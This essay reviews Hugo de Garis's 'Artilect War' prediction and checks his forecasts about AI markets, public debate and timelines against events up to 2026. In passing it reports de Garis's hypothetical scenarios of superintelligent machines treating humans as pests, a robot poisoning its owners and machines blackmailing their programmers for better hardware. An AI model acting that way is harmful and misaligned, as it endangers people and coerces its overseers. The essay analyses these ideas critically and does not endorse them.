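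Kurzweil supported this by saying that computers had become a billion times more powerful in 25 years and would do so again. That would require a doubling every ten months, which is faster than the usual versions of Moore's law. De Garis asked how the machines would feel about an inferior species, without challenging the claim about their power. He answered that they might treat people like mosquitoes, and slapped his own forearm to show what he meant.

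The Register complained that Kurzweil's claims had gone unchallenged. *With Horizon, the BBC abandons science*, a fuller version of the review, called de Garis a "sock puppet" whom the BBC had brought in for balance, although he shared Kurzweil's basic belief and merely disliked the outcome. This is rude, but it describes their disagreement well. Both men assumed that vastly superhuman machines were possible but differed over what would happen to people.

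De Garis had already answered the merging proposal in his draft, where he called it naive. He argued that it would work only if all of humanity converted at the same speed, which wouldn't happen because some people would refuse and rich countries would convert before poor ones. He calculated that a grain of sugar could hold trillions of times as much computing capacity as a brain, so the gap between converts and everyone else would be huge. He called a person with such a grain in their head an "artilect in human disguise".

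He imagined a young mother who adds the grain to her baby's brain. The child would then spend only about a trillionth of its mental capacity on human thoughts, so in his view she would have killed her baby. He expected the Terrans to hate Cyborgs as much as artilects, and to become even more paranoid because they couldn't easily tell a Cyborg from a human.

His point about speed is strong. De Garis worried that some people would convert faster than others, but machines might also improve too fast for anyone to join them. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, later raised this related problem, which the blog post *Future Technology* illustrates with a person trying to hitch a lift from an oncoming train.

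He had less reason to be sure that people would hate the Cyborgs. Van der Pool described two paralysed men, one who controlled objects through a sensor in his brain and another who could make a few basic sounds through a computer. If the first Cyborgs are patients like these, most people will start out sympathetic, and it isn't obvious when their sympathy would turn to hatred. De Garis admitted that a future in which everyone became a Cyborg was "harder to judge" than his other peaceful scenarios, and that billions of people might experiment with it. By 2008, he was counting the Cyborgs as a third camp.

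### Ben Goertzel's verdict

In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, Goertzel recalled a colleague asking whether de Garis was "truly insane or not". Goertzel thought he certainly wasn't, and admired him for confronting large moral questions while most of their colleagues kept to narrow research problems. He wrote that the world could use more mad scientists like de Garis.

But Goertzel found de Garis's political predictions "much less convincing than his scientific work". He doubted that there would be another world war, and suspected that if one came, it would be about religion, money and national pride. He expected the argument between AI's supporters and opponents to be a huge part of public debate over the next century, mixed with those older quarrels. Goertzel offered no more evidence for his forecast than de Garis did, but it is easier to believe, because people have often fought over religion,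 money and national pride and have never fought over which species should be dominant.

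## From the essay to the 2005 book, and its forecasts in 2026

De Garis spent more than a decade expanding the argument that Goertzel found unconvincing. He already had an early draft of a book online when KurzweilAI.net published the essay. The "Second Version, 2001" followed after he moved to Utah State University. Its first chapter made the essay's case at length and ended with a question close to the essay's title: "Do we build gods, or do we build our potential exterminators?" For a few years, this draft was the only version of the book that anyone could read. *ai future* (2004), by students at Stanford University, cited it as his "on-line book".

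ETC Publications, a small press in California, published the printed book in 2005. Three years later, de Garis condensed it into 11 pages for the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a person can), held in Memphis.

The printed book apparently kept the draft's main ideas. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, cited specific pages of the book for the views that the rise of the machines would be morally good, that it calls for a new religion, and that it may be inherent in the laws of physics. All three views appear in the draft, although there de Garis imagined the last as a belief that alien artilects might hold.

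### What de Garis changed

In the essay, de Garis said he was both Cosmist and Terran. According to the draft, after he had presented both cases for about ten years, his friends called him a hypocrite for demanding a choice that he wouldn't make himself. "Fair enough," he thought, and declared himself a Cosmist at heart. But in 2008 he again described himself as "highly ambivalent".

The Cyborgs gained importance more slowly. In the draft, de Garis considered giving them their own camp but made them a subgroup of the Cosmists, partly to keep the story simple. His 2008 paper made them a third camp, which changed the war very little, except that the Terrans would attack sooner because of them.

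De Garis also found a better answer to readers who asked why an artilect would harm anyone. In the essay, he wrote that artilects might decide people were pests. While he was at Xiamen University in China, he told Bruno Bayley of Vice that they might remove the oxygen from the air because it was bad for their circuits. He compared this to the way he killed bacteria, without caring, whenever he walked across a carpet.

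### From a space colony to a coup

The biggest change was in how the war would start. In the essay, de Garis went straight from mutual hatred to a major war. In the draft, he added the steps in between. Household robots improve every year until people become uneasy, and extremists begin to sabotage the companies and assassinate their chiefs. Most people still accept the machines as long as nobody gets hurt. Then something goes badly wrong, such as a robot poisoning its owners or a network of machines blackmailing its programmers for better hardware.

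The United Nations then tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Japan might hold out, for fear of losing sales to Korea or China, but eventually nearly every country adopts the ban. The Cosmists form a secret society and, posing as a mining company, send several hundred people to an asteroid. There they build artilects and a weapon better than anything on Earth. When the Terrans discover the plan, they want to destroy the colony but don't dare.

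De Garis wrote that this set the stage for billions of deaths, but he had described a state of deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union spent four decades in a similar position without attacking each other. He needed to explain why the Terrans would eventually strike, and he doesn't do so convincingly in the draft.

The 2008 paper has no space colony. De Garis now expected a world government by about 2050, and in his new scenario the Terrans start the war by seizing it in a coup, timed to come before any artilects exist. The need to act before then gives the Terrans a reason to strike, which the draft lacked. But the world government undermines his older argument that nobody could enforce a ban, because a government powerful enough to be worth seizing could probably also inspect laboratories.

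The draft also contradicts the essay's claim that there was "no way out". De Garis listed eight ways humanity might avoid catastrophe and rejected most of them, but he called one "definitely a plausible scenario". In it, people gradually get used to the artilects, which then leave the planet. In another scenario, the Cosmists escape into space and build artilects that leave the solar system. He thought this "might just be the one that happens in reality", although he considered it unlikely because the Terrans would eventually build a missile fast enough to catch the Cosmists. Someone who takes these outcomes seriously can reasonably fear a war but shouldn't call it "almost certain", as de Garis did in the same draft.

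### The book as religious apocalypse

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Believers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular robotics books, which gave them the authority of science. In 2010, Geraci treated Moravec's and Kurzweil's books as the main examples and listed *The Artilect War* among the works supporting them.

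The first element fits de Garis well, since he complained in the essay about "our pathetic little lives of 80 years". He was also open about the religion, calling Cosmism a "scientist's religion" in the draft.

But the third element fits him poorly. Moravec and Kurzweil expected people to copy their minds into machines and live forever. De Garis agreed that many would want this, but he thought the human part of such a machine would soon be negligible. A Cosmist who stayed human could expect no reward, and might be killed by the godlike machines he helped build. The ancient writers also promised that good would triumph, but de Garis promised neither side victory and gave each a chapter of arguments. Geraci noted that two other authors, Kevin Warwick and David Levy, departed from the usual pattern, and de Garis arguably belongs with them.

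Geraci's comparison with Japan is a bigger problem for de Garis. In the Shinto and Buddhist traditions, objects can be sacred or take part in sacred activities, and Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots. Geraci argued that such beliefs helped the Japanese welcome robots into public life. If he is right, fear of machines depends partly on culture, and humanity might not divide in the same way everywhere. But people who welcome a factory robot may feel differently about a machine that could exterminate them.

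De Garis's forecasts have to be checked against what happened, because a religious motive doesn't make a prediction false. Geraci didn't claim that it does.

### A market bigger than the world economy

In the essay, de Garis predicted that within 10 to 20 years the world would spend "hundreds of trillions of dollars a year" on brain-based computing. According to the World Bank, world output was about $34 trillion in 2001 and just under $100 trillion in 2021, the end of his forecast period. Even $200 trillion, the lowest amount that fits his words, would be about twice the world's output in 2021.

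In the draft, he expected the same market to be worth "more than a trillion dollars" by 2020, which is much more sensible but was still too early. The research firm IDC put AI spending in 2020 at about $50 billion. Another firm, Gartner, put 2025 spending at nearly $1.5 trillion, but its broad definition included phones and personal computers with AI features.

Narrower figures are smaller but still large. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) that Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter, about 93 percent of it from data centres. At that rate, its data-centre business brings in about $430 billion a year. De Garis's trillion arrived around five years late on the broad definition.

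He was less accurate about the products. He expected the money to come from robots that cleaned houses, taught children and kept people company. Much of it has instead gone into data centres, which run software that people use on a screen.

### When the debate arrived

De Garis bet in the essay that the artilect debate would be on everyone's mind "within a few years". In the draft he gave intellectuals until 2010 to start it, and he expected it to spread as ordinary people bought machines that could hold a conversation. At first these would be "just amusing toys", and people would joke about their mistakes. After a few years of rapid improvement, everyone would wonder how smart the companies would let the machines become.

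This is a good description of what happened with chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But de Garis had imagined that millions of people would own talking robots by about 2011.

He had hoped to speed things up with a film, and in 2001 he belonged to a small company called Artilect Productions. According to *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), he was the technical consultant for a Hollywood film due in 2013, and Steven Spielberg was planning one called *Robopocalypse*. De Garis therefore expected the subject to be mainstream by 2014, but Spielberg never made his film. By then de Garis had retired from brain building and was filming lectures on advanced mathematics and physics for YouTube.

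The book did little to start the debate either. In *Why "The Artilect War" by Hugo de Garis is a Must Read*, Cullers was grateful that de Garis had written for people without technical training, but Cullers's local library had to borrow a copy from a college in Michigan.

The year 2014 was a reasonable guess for newspapers and universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* that summer, and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in December that AI could end the human race. For the wider public, 2023 is a better date. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) that American opinion had turned against the pace of development. But people can hold that view because they fear for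 their jobs, without ever thinking about which species should be dominant.

The debate therefore reached the public about 22 years after the essay. Peter Singer had not written the book on "Artilect Ethics" that de Garis wanted from him, but in 2009 he and Agata Sagan published a newspaper column on whether robots could have rights, one of the questions de Garis had wanted philosophers to answer. In 2022, Singer and Yip Fai Tse published a paper on how AI affects animals.

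De Garis complained in 2008 that philosophers were "largely unaware of the issue". This was a little unfair, because Bostrom had published a paper on the ethics of superintelligent machines five years earlier.

### Cosmists and Terrans today

A few well-known people come close to de Garis's idea of a Cosmist. Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, and de Garis said the two shared essentially the same vision, except that Goertzel expected the artilects to arrive peacefully. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who later won the Turing Award, argued in a 2023 talk that people should plan for AI to succeed them rather than resist it.

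The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in his book *Life 3.0* (2017) that Google's co-founder Larry Page had defended digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution. Page also accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for putting humans first. De Garis had anticipated that insult when he told Bayley, "We have racism now, but wait till you see species-ism."

Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* goes much further, presenting Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman as believers in a new religion in which humanity is only a transitional species. This is a critic's description, and it conflicts with what Altman, at least, has publicly proposed.

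The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far machines may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

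No Cosmist in de Garis's sense would say that. In the draft, he expected the heads of the brain-building companies to resist any limit on intelligence because they would lose money and influence. But OpenAI's limits would rise over time, so the company could agree to them and still eventually build something like an artilect. OpenAI would also give up much less by proposing a limit than by obeying one.

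The Terrans are harder to match to a present-day group. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who did most to create modern neural networks. But they wanted the ban to last only until the public supported the work and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely, whereas de Garis's Terrans would not accept such conditions.

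The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults. About 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. De Garis's lecture audiences had split about evenly, although his question explicitly mentioned the risk of extermination.

The survey question was different, and respondents could oppose building now while hoping to build later. Still, the result suggests that his audiences were unusually adventurous. In the draft, de Garis suspected that most people would become Terrans once the threat seemed real, because fear is so powerful. That guess looks more accurate than his audience votes. It also weakens his claim that an even split would make the conflict especially bitter.

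De Garis expected violence to begin with extremists. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a threat that it linked to a man formerly associated with Stop AI, a protest group that professes nonviolence. The threat fits his forecast about where violence would start, but a threat from one man is far from an organised campaign of sabotage.

The rivalry between states fits his predictions better than the rivalry between ideologies does. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University's website, invites readers to consider which AI "camp or tribe" they belong to, but it mainly argues that the "Free World" needs a new philosophy of war to win the race to general AI. Such a race doesn't require Cosmists, because officers who don't share their beliefs can want the best machines simply because a rival might get them first.

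### Climbing time

De Garis said one correspondent's objection made him think more than any other. The objection was that if machines improved quickly enough, artilects would exist before people had finished arguing about them, and the war between Cosmists and Terrans would never happen.

In the draft, de Garis answered with the idea of "climbing time", the number of years between the first signs of intelligence in machines and when their intelligence begins to grow explosively. If it were under about five years, the debate would not have time to become a war, but ten years might be enough. There could still be what he called a "species dominance war" between people and artilects, which he gave people no chance of winning.

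De Garis wanted the public to understand how deceptive exponential growth can be. He gave the example of a quantity that starts at 0.1 and keeps doubling. It reaches only 12.8 after seven doublings, but exceeds 400,000 after another fifteen.

De Garis expected the climb to begin no earlier than 2030 and to last at least ten years, probably much longer. He reasoned that researchers would have to work out the brain one piece at a time and copy each piece into their machines. He admitted he might be wrong. Researchers later found a way to build capable machines without first understanding the brain, which removed his main reason for expecting a slow climb.

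The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects a fast climb. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Machines that can do AI research could improve their own successors, so the first forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the end of de Garis's climb.

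The beginning is harder to date. If the first signs of intelligence came with ChatGPT in late 2022, the climb will have taken between four and five years, and de Garis's rule predicts no artilect war. If the first signs came in 2012, when neural networks began to beat other methods at recognising objects in photographs, the climb will have taken about 15 years, easily long enough for a war to develop. The later date seems closer to what he meant, because he expected the public to react to machines they could talk to.

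On that reading, the 2026 forecasts are worse news than the essay in that they leave people less time to respond. De Garis thought people would have decades to argue, organise and perhaps stop the builders. He also expected to die in the 2030s, before the danger arrived, but if the AI Futures Project is right, it will arrive when he is about 80.

A deliberate slowdown in AI development would give engineers more time to make the machines safe, which is why many people want one. By de Garis's reasoning, it would also give the two camps more time to harden their positions and arm themselves. But they could also use that time to negotiate, and he never showed that they would choose to fight.
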